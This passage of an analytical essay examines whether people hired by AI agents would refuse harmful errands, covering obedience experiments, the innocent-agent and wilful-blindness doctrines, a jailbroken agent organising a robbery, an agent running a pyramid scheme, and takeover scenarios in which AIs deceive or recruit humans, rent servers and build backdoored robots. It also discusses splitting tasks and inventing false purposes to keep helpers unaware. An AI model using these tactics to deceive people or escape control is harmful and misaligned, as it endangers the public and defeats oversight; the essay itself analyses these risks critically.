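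A gap of 11 people between groups of 40 is unlikely to be chance, but the variation both made the volunteers' job easier and gave them a companion who kept pressing the switches. Companions made a great difference in another variation, in which two actors posing as fellow teachers walked away from the machine and 36 of 40 volunteers also refused to finish. Some of the increase from 26 to 37 may therefore come from the companion's example. A courier who takes errands from an app usually can't see whether anyone else refused the same job, whereas the Google employees who protested against Project Maven could see thousands of colleagues objecting.

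The volunteers with the side task also could hear the screams and knew what their test was leading to. Milgram goes straight from this result to the division of labour, under which a person sees only a small part of the whole, but his volunteers had seen all of it. The variation shows that people rarely refuse to contribute to harm they don't inflict themselves, even when they can hear the victim, so there is little reason to expect a courier who sees only an envelope to refuse more often.

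A 2025 study that used Milgram's procedure, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, also links a narrower role to more obedience.

In Milgram's experiments, only a third as many volunteers obeyed to the end when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone as when he was in the room. Software also gives instructions from a distance, so it might carry less authority than a person who is present. But a requester on an app can refuse to pay, a threat that Milgram's experimenter could not make.

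### What the volunteers thought they were doing

Some of Milgram's volunteers doubted that the shocks were real. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 variations, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. In an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded immediately after the experiments, most of the obedient volunteers said they had continued because they did not think the learner was really being harmed, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019).

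This evidence is weak, since someone who has just gone to 450 volts has a good reason to say he never believed the shocks were real. Some volunteers behaved as if they did believe it. One man asked the experimenter what would happen if the learner was dead, then carried on to the end. Nick Haslam, Loughnan and Perry point out in *Meta-Milgram* that the rate of obedience varied strikingly across the 23 conditions, and that each condition had few participants. The figure of 26 out of 40 is therefore not a general measure of how obedient people are.

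Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, reject the idea of blind obedience for a different reason. In their own mock prison, run for the BBC, men assigned to be guards or prisoners did not automatically play those parts. They acted as members of a group only as far as they identified with it. Haslam and Reicher argue that people who follow a harmful authority similarly do so because they have adopted its cause.

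*Engaged followership and toxic science* applies this argument to Milgram's volunteers. In one set of interviews, 11 of 46 said without prompting that they had given the shocks because they were convinced the experiment was important. Obedience fell to 48 percent when Milgram moved from Yale to commercial premises in Bridgeport, and to 20 percent when the experimenter had no academic affiliation. A social worker who took part told Milgram a year later that he was appalled at having put the value of a memory experiment above not hurting someone.

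If Haslam and Reicher are right, Milgram's volunteers were acting for a false purpose, because they thought the experiment was about memory when it was about obedience. Someone who wanted help with a harmful plan might then do better to invent a worthy purpose than to give none, since people who are told nothing may wonder what the plan is for.

The evidence for this is at most suggestive. Eleven out of 46 is a minority, and volunteers in Bridgeport may have trusted the experimenter less without Yale's backing. But the rival explanation, that volunteers thought nobody was being harmed, also depends on what the experimenter told them. He said that the shocks were painful but not dangerous and that it was essential to continue, and the volunteers could not check either statement.

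Even people who know the purpose of their work may not refuse to do it. *Shock Treatment*, which reports a restaging of Milgram's research, cites historical studies concluding that Adolf Eichmann and other Nazi perpetrators knew exactly what they were doing and believed in it. Telling people the purpose of their work is a safeguard only if some of them would object to that purpose.

### Crowd workers who were told their labels would help

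Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested the effect of a stated purpose in an ordinary labour market. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk to mark objects in images, without telling them it was an experiment. One group watched a video that thanked them and explained that they would be helping researchers identify tumour cells. Another group watched a video that gave the same instructions but no purpose, and called the cells "objects of interest". The remaining workers were given no purpose either, and were told that the requester would discard their labels.

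Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the next, and so on down to a minimum of 2 cents. They could stop whenever they liked. Each image contained 90 cells, and Chandler and Kapelner measured accuracy as the share of cells that a worker marked within two pixels of the centre.

| What workers learned about the purpose | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Average accuracy per worker |
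|---|---|---|---|
| The labels would help cancer researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| Nothing | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| The requester would discard the labels | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

Workers who heard about the cancer research were somewhat more likely to take part than those who heard nothing, and clearly more likely to label five or more images, but they were not significantly more accurate. Workers who expected their labels to go unused labelled about as many images as those who heard nothing, but less accurately. When Chandler and Kapelner analysed every image instead of each worker's average, these workers' accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower.

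These comparisons have some limitations. Only the group that learned the purpose was also thanked, so the thanks may explain part of the effect. Accuracy figures cover only people who stayed to label something. Some workers who were told no purpose also thought of an innocent one themselves. One wrote afterwards, "I assumed the 'objects' were cells", and another suggested that the requester use crowd workers for similar tasks in pathology.

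More than three quarters of the workers who heard nothing about the purpose did the work, as did 72 percent of those who knew it was pointless. Withholding the purpose therefore loses a requester few workers. But a requester with an attractive purpose benefits from stating it, and doing so did not make the labels less accurate. This weakens the argument that data companies must hide the purpose to keep the data objective, at least for labelling.

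Chandler and Kapelner tested only a purpose that almost everyone would support. They did not tell any group that the labels would go to an army or a police force, so their figures don't show how many workers would have left if told this. The purpose they gave also appears to have been untrue, since the images were ten look-alikes they had made by photo editing, which could hardly have helped cancer researchers. Like Milgram, they got more cooperation by giving people a false purpose, though their task was harmless.

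### An unfair order from an AI supervisor

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions*, ran four experiments with 1,701 people in total to test whether knowing that an unethical order comes from software affects how far people will follow it.

In the first experiment, 491 participants played a human resources officer at a company that needed to cut pay. They read about Jamie Williams, a personal assistant who earned $38,500 and was the single parent of a two-year-old, and recommended a cut of between nothing and $5,000. A supervisor then told them the cut should be above average, at $4,151, because single parents tend to miss more days. The supervisor was a senior specialist named Alex Davie for some participants and an AI program named CompNet for others. Both groups learned that the supervisor would decide their promotions and pay. They then made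 a final recommendation.

Lanz and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the supervisor's figure of $4,151. They divided the change between the first and final recommendations by the distance from the first recommendation to that figure, so 0 meant no movement and 1 meant full obedience. The average was 0.31 for the human supervisor, Alex Davie, and 0.24 for the AI, CompNet. Someone who started at $1,000 and moved by the average amount would have ended at about $1,977 under Davie and $1,756 under CompNet.

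The difference was small but statistically significant, and Lanz and colleagues found the same pattern in all four experiments. The difference was larger among people who said they generally obey their superiors without dissent. An analysis of participants' written reasons suggested that they followed the AI less because they thought it had less of a mind, with less ability to plan or feel empathy.

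People may therefore be somewhat warier of an unfair order from an AI, but this is modest protection. Nobody lost any pay in the scenario, and participants still moved about a quarter of the way towards the AI's figure. They also knew that CompNet was an AI, whereas RentAHuman listings that had arrived through automated channels were labelled "human", so a worker wary of AI requesters would not have known which listings to avoid.

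CompNet also gave the reason for its order, and that reason made the order unfair. An instruction to cut Jamie Williams's salary by $4,151, with no mention of single parents, would have looked harsh but could have seemed to be based on performance. Participants would have found it much harder to recognise as discrimination.

### Feeling responsible

People who act under orders may also feel that the action is less their own. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders*, had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent who delivered painful shocks, and a victim. They estimated the volunteers' sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action, from intentional binding. This is people's tendency to perceive an action and its result as closer together in time when they feel in control of the action.

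The agents had a weaker sense of agency when they followed coercive orders than when they chose freely. The commanders' sense of agency also fell when they made somebody else deliver the shock. Perhaps neither person fully feels like the author of the harm, although both know it is happening. But intentional binding measures the sense of agency only indirectly, and a weaker sense of agency does not show that people would do worse things or that they are less responsible.

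People using an automated system may feel responsible for it without being ready to act on that responsibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on people using self-driving vehicles. The more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay alert enough to take over if something went wrong. Overall, respondents said they accepted responsibility for the vehicle, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control. The study measured intentions, which may differ from what drivers do in an emergency.

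### Openly dishonest instructions

The best evidence that people do refuse instructions comes from Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their task, a person reports the results of ten die rolls and earns a cent for each point reported, so lying can earn them more. In one study, 390 people acted as principals and wrote instructions for a human agent and an AI agent to do the reporting. Köbis and colleagues then recruited 975 other people as the human agents and paid them to follow the instructions.

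Human and AI agents almost always complied when a principal asked for honest reports, but they differed when a principal asked for outright cheating. Across this task and a second one about taxes, human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat, even though refusing cost them money. Many reported the true rolls instead.

The AI agents complied in about 95 percent of cases in the die task and about 60 percent in the tax task, where cheating meant declaring no earnings to avoid a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. To check whether the gap between the two kinds of agent came from principals writing them different instructions, Köbis and colleagues swapped the instructions, and the gap remained.

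The AI figures may already be out of date, because they come from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The human figures should stay accurate for longer, although the stakes were a few cents and people who depended on the income might have complied more often. Ending the principal's instructions with an explicit ban on misreporting the die reduced the AI agents' cheating more than a general reminder about fairness did, but whoever adds such a ban has to foresee the particular kind of cheating.

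The agents could refuse because they could see the lie. Someone told to report a six when the die shows a two knows what is wrong with the instruction. If the principal had split the job so that one person read the die and another copied numbers from a prepared sheet without seeing the die, the second person would not have known there was anything to refuse.

People can't object to a lie they have no means of detecting, so hiding the aim removes the kind of refusal that Köbis and colleagues measured. They did not test this directly, because all of their agents knew the aim. People who don't know the aim could still turn the job down because of the pay or a general suspicion.

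People who delegate a task may also avoid spelling out what they want. In two earlier studies by Köbis and colleagues, about 95 percent of people who reported their own die rolls were honest. When people had to give a machine an exact rule for each roll, about 75 percent asked for honesty. When they could instead set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 percent asked for honesty. The dial let them cheat without writing down any false numbers.

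Plain-language instructions produced much less dishonesty than the dial, and in the die task principals asked human and AI agents to cheat about equally often. But many people who use an AI agent will give it only a goal. If the agent then works out the method and hires people for separate steps, a dishonest plan could go ahead without any person having stated it or seen all of it. The principal and each worker could then say they never asked for it.

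### Harmless-looking parts of a harmful plan

None of these experiments had people carry out a harmful plan without knowing its purpose. Milgram's volunteers heard the screams, Lanz and colleagues' participants read the discriminatory reason, and Köbis and colleagues' agents could see the die. Chandler and Kapelner didn't tell some workers the purpose, but the task was harmless. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, came closer by splitting the roles along a chain of command and varying whether a human or a robot carried out the order, but their participants knew the order was for a painful shock.

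A direct test would have an AI divide a staged burglary of an office building belonging to the researchers among strangers, with errands such as delivering an envelope, photographing the side entrance and calling the front desk. Some groups would be told that they were updating a directory and others would be given no explanation, to show whether a false purpose reassures people more than silence does. The researchers could also vary whether participants can talk to each other and whether they know that an AI is in charge.

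Experimenters would also need to run the same errands for an innocent purpose. Otherwise they could not tell people who had noticed something from people who are suspicious of everything, and workers who refuse both versions equally often are not much of a check on either.

An experiment that hides the purpose of instructions would be hard to run without deceiving people. Köbis and colleagues did not deceive anyone in their studies, and did not need to, because their agents could see what they were being asked to do.

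## Criminal law and the helper who did not know

For more than four centuries, courts have been judging people who did harm without knowing it. In English law and systems derived from it, someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime is usually an "innocent agent", and the planner is guilty. This works reasonably well when the planner is a person the police can find. But no court can convict an AI, so when an AI agent makes the plan, it is not obvious who is to blame.

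### How blame passes to the planner

Most serious crimes require both a prohibited act, such as giving someone poison, and a guilty mind, which for murder means roughly an intention to kill or seriously injure. If a waiter unknowingly serves a drink that someone else has poisoned, the waiter has done the act without a guilty mind, while the poisoner has the guilty mind but didn't serve the drink.

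The innocent agent doctrine joins the two elements by treating the helper's act as the planner's own. *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide from the Attorney-General's Department, explains the two conditions that Australia's federal Criminal Code sets. The planner must have the guilty mind that each part of the offence requires, and must have procured (intentionally caused) conduct that would have been an offence if the planner had done it personally. A passenger who keeps buying a driver drinks only aids the offence of drunk driving, but one who secretly spikes the driver's drinks procures it.

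In *Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse did not use it, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court treated the boy's act as the mother's, so she was guilty of murder, even though she had not chosen him or known that he would be involved. This suggests that people who let software find their helpers can't escape blame just because they never knew who the helpers were.

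The doctrine also covers crimes in which the planner and the helper each carry out a part. If a fraudster sends a shop a false order and an unwitting courier collects the goods, the false order and the collection together make up the crime.

Alldridge (1990), in *Innocent Agency*, argues that the doctrine conflicts with the principle of legality, under which the law must define a crime before anyone can be punished for it. The difficulty is clearest with offences that only certain people can commit. Under the Australian code, an outsider who forces a public official to abuse their office does not commit the official's offence, because the outsider holds no office.

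### Two cases behind the doctrine

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the doctrine to AI agents that hire people through online marketplaces. Krook cites two English cases in support, but one is a poor fit and he misstates an important fact about the other.

In 1573, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, intending to kill her. She gave it to their daughter, who died. According to the case summary *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, the court held that Saunders had murdered his daughter and that his wife, who did not know about the poison, was innocent. Bayliss, in *Transferred malice*, teaches the case as an example of a different rule, under which an intention to kill one person counts when another dies. The case is good authority for the wife's innocence, but Saunders had not meant her to pass the apple on, so *Michael* is a better precedent for a planner who wants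 someone else to deliver the poison.

In the other case, from 1975, a man named Leak persuaded a friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak* explains that a jury convicted Cogan of rape because his belief that she consented was unreasonable. Krook writes, incorrectly, that Cogan was never charged. The House of Lords then ruled in another case that a genuine belief in consent was a defence even if it was unreasonable, so the Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's conviction, but it upheld Leak's for aiding and abetting. In the judgment, quoted in *Regina v Cogan and Another*, the court said Leak had used Cogan "as a means to procure a criminal purpose".

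Someone who relies on the doctrine of innocent agency may still be arrested, tried and convicted before a higher court clears them.

### When a vague job amounts to knowledge

The doctrine protects only helpers who did not know. As Krook notes, English law convicts someone of aiding an offence only if they knew its essential facts. This rule could tempt people to avoid finding out, so courts developed the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which they treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

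In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate action to avoid learning it. The court took the concept from criminal law and distinguished it from recklessness and negligence. In that case, a Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

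| State of mind | What it means | How it might apply to a courier carrying drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The person should have known of a serious risk but did not | Powder is leaking from the envelope, and he thinks nothing of it |
| Recklessness | The person knows of a serious, unjustified risk and goes ahead | He thinks it could well be drugs and delivers it anyway |
| Wilful blindness | The person believes a fact is highly probable and avoids confirming it | He is almost sure it is drugs and stops the sender from telling him |
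| Knowledge | The person knows the fact | He has seen the drugs |

A vague job description is therefore not enough by itself to make a worker criminally liable. RentAHuman's sample listing for collecting a package contains almost no detail, but most packages are harmless, so a worker who accepts the job has no reason to think a crime is highly probable. Someone who agrees to attend job interviews under another person's name, however, already knows about the deception.

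The hard cases fall in between. One is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Adili Chibuike Ejike v Public Prosecutor* (2019), whose facts are much like the courier's, though the stakes were far higher. Adili, an unemployed Nigerian man, asked a childhood friend for money. The friend promised him between $1,324 and $1,986, and another friend later told him to take a suitcase to Singapore. He learned about the trip two days before he left. His friends gave him $4,900 in cash, business cards for companies he had never worked for and a false vaccination certificate. Customs officers found almost two kilograms of methamphetamine in the suitcase. Adili told investigators that he had never asked what was in it or why he had to deliver it.

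The trial judge convicted him, and the death sentence was mandatory. Prosecutors argued that the secrecy, the money and the false papers would have made anyone suspicious, and that he had neither asked questions nor looked inside the unlocked case. But looking inside would not have helped, because the officers who searched the case found nothing until they cut open the lining.

The Court of Appeal acquitted him. *The Doctrine of Wilful Blindness in Drug Offences* (Whang, 2020) describes the court's approach as a limited extension of actual knowledge, with a three-part test. The person must have had a clear suspicion about the particular fact, a reasonable way to find out the truth, and a deliberate wish not to use it.

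The second part could matter a lot for people who work for AI agents. A courier who can't reach the requester has no obvious way to find out what an envelope is for. If he can ask, the agent may give a false but plausible answer. Asking might then help him in court, although he would know no more about the plan.

### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

In the best-known recent case of people who said they were tricked into a killing, the planners were human. Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died on 13 February 2017 after an attack with the nerve agent VX at an airport in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysian prosecutors charged two women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, with smearing the VX on his face. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a hidden-camera show.

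Their lawyers described weeks of preparation. A taxi driver introduced Aisyah to a North Korean who called himself James, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea Paid Kim Murder Suspect for Pranks, Malaysian Investigator Testifies*. James took her to a shopping mall to watch someone else perform a prank, and he filmed her performing three that day. Her lawyer told the court that she earned 600 ringgit ($152) a day for pranks on five days in January, the Associated Press (2018) reported. Doan had practised at an airport in Vietnam two weeks before the killing, according to BenarNews' *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says*.

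If this account is true, the rehearsals hid the purpose very effectively. Each earlier prank had been harmless, so a woman who wondered what the work was for could have thought back to them and felt reassured. The planners had also given the women a false purpose rather than none, as Milgram did with his volunteers.

In August 2018, after the prosecution presented its case, the judge refused to acquit the women accused of killing Kim Jong-nam. Stubley (2018) reports in *Kim Jong-nam murder* that he was not persuaded by their claim that they thought it was a prank, because there was no hidden television crew and nobody had tried to let Kim in on the joke. He inferred an intention to kill from the targeting of Kim's eyes, and thought the women had hurried to the toilets to wash off the poison. He also said there was enough evidence to infer a "well-planned conspiracy" between the women and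 four North Korean men. The women had not yet given evidence, and the judge had not reached a verdict.

Neither Aisyah nor Doan received a verdict on the murder charge. In March 2019, prosecutors dropped the case against Aisyah without giving a reason, according to DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019). The judge discharged her without acquitting her. Three weeks later, Doan pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of causing injury with a dangerous substance. The judge sentenced her to three years and four months from the date of her arrest, according to BenarNews' *Murder Charge Dropped for Second Defendant in Killing of Kim Jong Nam* (2019). Her lawyers still maintained that she had not known what the substance was.

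Doan's plea does not show what she believed, because it removed the risk of a mandatory death sentence for murder. The court never decided whether either woman was an innocent agent. If both were, the murderers were the four men, who had left Malaysia on the morning of the killing. Doan was the only person convicted over Kim's death, as the South China Morning Post noted when she went free in May.

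### An AI agent that starts a pyramid scheme

Krook's first scenario has no guilty planner whom the police could ever arrest. A user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent draws up a plan and an accounting structure, then hires people on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, to set up a company and organise meetings. Within weeks there is a working pyramid scheme, which pays its members from the fees of new recruits, and a fringe religion that the agent has written to inspire them. The user is shocked to find all this when they come back.

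| Party | What they did | Guilty mind | Liable, according to Krook |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Gave the agent a lawful goal | None | No |
| AI agent | Planned and coordinated the scheme | Not applicable | No |
| Developer | Built the agent | None | No |
| Hired person | Carried out part of the scheme | Depends on what they knew | Depends on what they knew |

The user wanted money but did not intend a crime. That lack of intent would no longer protect a user who learned where the money came from and let the agent continue.

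The innocent agent doctrine can't pass the blame to the AI that made the plan, because current law treats an AI system as property or a product, without legal personality or a mind that could be guilty. The Australian code's rule, for example, applies to "a person" who has the necessary fault element. The hired people may have done every act the offence requires, but nobody above them has a guilty mind that the law can join to those acts.

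Krook clears the developer because it did not foresee what the agent would do, but that conclusion depends on the evidence. If the developer's own tests had shown that its agents turned to fraud when told to make money, it could hardly claim that it did not foresee fraud.

Someone hired to book a hall for a meeting could easily be innocent. But the person who sets up the payments would probably see that new members' fees were going to earlier ones, and whoever speaks at the meetings has to explain to recruits how they will earn money. A pyramid scheme is hard to run without someone understanding it, so the example may leave a smaller responsibility gap than Krook suggests. A burglary divided into an envelope, a photograph and a phone call would be a better example, because each helper could finish the job without seeing anything wrong.

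### A user who wants the crime

In Krook's second scenario, a user asks an agent to help rob a bank. The user must first jailbreak the agent, which means getting around its safety restrictions. The agent hires one person to rent a van and others to drive it, teach the user to pick locks and provide firearms training. The user then robs the bank.

This is the easy case. The user acted with criminal intent and is guilty, and the user's messages to the AI agent can serve as evidence. The helpers are guilty if they knew about the robbery and innocent if they had no idea. The innocent agent doctrine could apply even if the user had stayed at home and left all the work to unknowing helpers, because it requires only that the user intentionally caused their acts.

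The judges in the Saunders case said that a man who orders a killing and then repents escapes blame for it only if he withdraws the order in time. By the same reasoning, a user who has second thoughts about a request would have to stop the agent, and perhaps everyone it had hired, to escape blame.

A user is harder to judge when their agent carries out a worse crime than the one they requested. Krook says the user is responsible if they foresaw the worse crime as a possible outcome, and cites *Chan Wing-siu*, a case from the 1980s. But the UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer that someone intended to assist or encourage the crime. Both cases also concerned human accomplices, who, unlike an AI agent, can be guilty of crimes themselves.

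If the user jailbroke the AI, the developer could argue that the user defeated its safeguards and so broke the chain of causation between its product and the robbery. Krook would allow this defence only if the jailbreak was sophisticated, because otherwise a company could install weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them.

### When intent is scattered or missing

In Krook's third kind of case, a user starts one AI agent, which starts others, and these hire people. Each branch may operate without information about the others, like the cells of a terrorist organisation. A user who built the system to commit a crime would be guilty, but one who gave it a lawful goal would probably not be, since each further agent makes the outcome harder to foresee. The agents might also run on models from several companies, and each developer could blame the others.

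Krook also considers a user whom nobody can identify, perhaps because they used a shell company or never had to open an account. The hired person may then be the only human the police can find. He warns that this would give the authorities a strong incentive to hold that person responsible, much as the case in Kuala Lumpur ended with a sentence for Doan alone. But the agent's messages to its workers might be the only surviving evidence of what the user wanted.

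Krook considers five variations, each with the same four parties, and counts 20 outcomes. Only one is clear liability, for the user who wants the crime. Ten depend on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no liability. He takes this as proof of a responsibility gap, but the count is misleading because five of the nine are for the AI agent, which can't be liable in any variation. A gap exists only when nobody is liable, and in each variation the hired person could be liable if they knew enough.

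### Whom the reforms would punish

Krook rejects holding AI agents themselves criminally liable. A court could ban an agent, but the user could open a new account and start another. Banning the underlying model would affect everyone who used it lawfully.

Krook would instead extend liability to the people and companies around the agent. For users, he suggests a law modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which would treat the user as the "keeper" of an agent that escapes control. The analogy depends on which kind of animal an agent resembles. Under the Act, the keeper of a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable for the harm it does even if they did not know that the individual animal was dangerous. With an ordinary dog, it generally matters whether the keeper knew about its unusual behaviour. Krook merges these rules and requires knowledge, so his version would not help much the first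 time an agent did something unexpected. He also considers making it an offence to jailbreak a model, but accepts that this could also apply to researchers who test safeguards.

For developers, he draws on an Australian idea called systems intentionality, under which a company's policies and routines can show what it intended even if no single manager intended it. He also proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intention or carelessness, for harm to society as a whole. Chemical manufacturers already face strict liability for some kinds of pollution, and they can't excuse a leak by saying that pipes are hard to seal. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not excuse harm by saying that more than twenty years of research have not produced a system that nobody can jailbreak.

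His most contentious proposal is strict liability for users and hired people for "common knowledge risks". He does not define these risks or say what penalties hired people would face. His discussion of hired people supports a milder negligence standard, under which they must take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents. If an agent asked someone to accept a huge transfer of money, for example, that person would have to make enquiries first. A worker who made sensible enquiries would meet this standard but could still be guilty under strict liability.

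One objection to strict liability is that it would punish the people who know least. It is meant to make people more careful, but care helps only if there is something to notice. A chemical company can inspect its pipes, but the courier can't inspect the plan, so he could protect himself only by refusing every envelope from a stranger. Under strict liability, the boy who found the vial in *Michael* would in principle be to blame, though he was too young for any court to convict.

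Supporters could answer that this pressure is useful because workers who risked prosecution would refuse unexplained jobs, and marketplaces would have to tell them more. This might work where workers have plenty of other offers. On RentAHuman, where workers far outnumber jobs, somebody would probably take an unexplained job anyway. Common knowledge also varies. A software engineer in San Francisco may have heard about a new AI scam months before a data worker in a Kenyan refugee camp.

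Krook's list of parties leaves out the marketplace, which is a better candidate than the worker for a duty to check. It holds the money, sees all the listings from an account and can refuse to publish them. It could have noticed that one account was recruiting seven people to call the same library. It can't see errands posted elsewhere, so checking wouldn't stop a planner who spread a job over several sites, but the marketplace would still see more than any of the workers.

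### Suing for damages

A victim who wants compensation doesn't need to prove a crime. Krook sets out the usual English test for negligence, under which the defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care and failed to meet it, causing harm and loss. The duty extends to people whom the defendant could reasonably foresee injuring. A courier who delivers a sealed envelope with no warning signs would probably not be negligent, but one who ignored leaking powder might be.

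Foreseeability is also the main obstacle to suing users. Someone who tells an agent to send an email can expect it to write one, and might be responsible if the email is defamatory, but someone who asks an agent to make money may not foresee that it will run a pyramid scheme. As these incidents become better known, courts may expect users to foresee more of them.

Developers face a higher standard because they are experts, but they can defend themselves by showing that they followed a practice that responsible professionals accept. The practice must also be logical, so developers can't excuse poor safeguards by showing that the rest of the industry's are equally poor.

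One test of whether someone took enough care compares the expected harm with the cost of preventing it. Omitting a precaution is negligent when P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the loss it would cause and B is the burden of the precaution. Suppose a marketplace knows that one listing in a thousand will cause a loss of $50,000. The expected loss is $50 a listing, so a $2 check that prevented it would clearly be worthwhile. Mehta and Deshkumar's screening rules would cost far less than that to run. B usually covers only the cost of the precaution, so a company that left out the $2 check could not excuse itself by pointing to the benefits of its AI, even a cure for cancer. Krook counts those benefits in B, and worries that developers will claim they outweigh almost any harm.

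A victim also needs a defendant who can pay, and most couriers can't. Krook discusses a proposal to group a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation", tied to an identified human, that could sign contracts, spend money and pay fines. A victim could sue it without working out which agent made the plan. But a user could put very little money into the corporation, so lawmakers would have to require a minimum balance or insurance before it could hire anyone.

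## Takeover scenarios that depend on human helpers

Some researchers worry about an AI that escapes human control for good and perhaps kills everyone, in which case nobody would be left to collect fines or damages. A common objection is that an AI has no body, so it can write an email but can't carry a parcel or repair a generator. The usual reply is that people would do these things for it, many without knowing what their work was for.

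None of these scenarios has happened. They are arguments told as stories, and they differ in how many helpers an AI would need, what the helpers would know and how long it would need them. The length of time matters a great deal to whether helpers could stop a takeover, because withholding help can only work while the AI still needs it.

### A single delivery

Yudkowsky (2007), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagined an AI that suddenly becomes much more intelligent than any human. It designs new biological molecules and orders them by email from commercial laboratories. The laboratories send them to someone the AI has paid, blackmailed or fooled with a background story, and this person mixes them as instructed. The mixture forms a primitive molecular-scale machine, which helps to build better ones. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week.

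The helper is given an instruction with either a false purpose or none, and his part may be over in an afternoon. After that, the AI has its own tools, and Yudkowsky thinks it would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. The helper therefore has the only chance to refuse, and he doesn't know that anything depends on his choice.

Fifteen years later, Yudkowsky told a similar story in *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long supported his work. The helper in this story has "no idea they're dealing with an AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people. *AGI Ruin* argues that people must get a dangerous system right on the first critical try, because a failure would kill everyone. The baristas in Stockholm could be warier of Mona's next order after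 the eggs, but this helper would have no chance to learn from the mistake.

Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. Yudkowsky says people have raised this objection less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. AlphaFold 2 does weaken the objection, but designing new proteins that assemble themselves into a working machine is much harder than predicting a protein's shape. His case for such machines rests on theoretical analysis of what is physically possible.

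The MIRI essay also presents the story as a lower bound on what a sufficiently intelligent system could do, since such a system might well think of something better. This makes the argument hard to refute, because a flaw in the plan counts only against that plan. It also makes the story weak evidence, because the undescribed alternatives may have flaws too. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence, but they accept that blocking one route doesn't settle the overall risk while others may be open.

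### Allies, electricians and factory workers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Cold Takes, that an AI would not have to be more intelligent than people to defeat humanity if there were enough copies of it. He supposes that developing a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used to develop it could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that these AIs would work together against humanity, and leaves why they would do so to later posts.

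People could switch off the AIs' servers, so the AIs would want premises of their own. According to Cold Takes, they might recruit human allies through deception or threats, or with an honest promise of better treatment once AIs were in charge. They would show these allies how to make money, then ask them to rent servers and buy property. Because a person would officially own everything, the authorities would struggle to detect the danger. Even a single AI might start this way, and from outside its activity could look like a few people renting computers to trade on financial markets.

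Allies who accept the AIs' promise know they are working for AIs, but most of the people who worked at such a site would not. An electrician who wired the building would know the owner's name, and a driver who delivered the servers would know the address. Karnofsky also imagines "unwitting, or allied" humans helping to manufacture robots with hidden back doors that the AIs could later use to take control. Unwitting workers on that production line would know they were making robots, but not that the robots had back doors.

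It would suit the AIs to use both allies who know the plan and helpers who don't. They would want few allies, because any ally could betray the plan, whereas a helper such as an electrician wouldn't know enough to betray it. Milgram expected the manager of a destructive organisation to divide the work in a similar way.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others, describes a rapid industrial build-up in which people do physical work under the direction of AI. The workers know that an AI is giving the orders and that they are building up industry. They can't tell whether the AI wants what its owners want, and the owners may not be able to tell either.

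AI 2027 says that much of its scenario is guesswork. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, published an earlier scenario in August 2021 that foresaw, among other things, sweeping controls on AI chip exports. This record is some reason to take his technical forecasts seriously, but it doesn't indicate how millions of workers would behave.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which a safety rule makes AGI systems depend on human helpers. The public will not tolerate AGI systems that affect people without their consent, so companies confine the systems to special facilities. The systems operate robots freely inside these facilities but can act outside them only through people who have agreed to deal with them. The facilities come to run whole companies, whose employees spend most of their time carrying out instructions.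 Critch and Tsimerman call such an employee "a kind of physically embodied rubber stamp".

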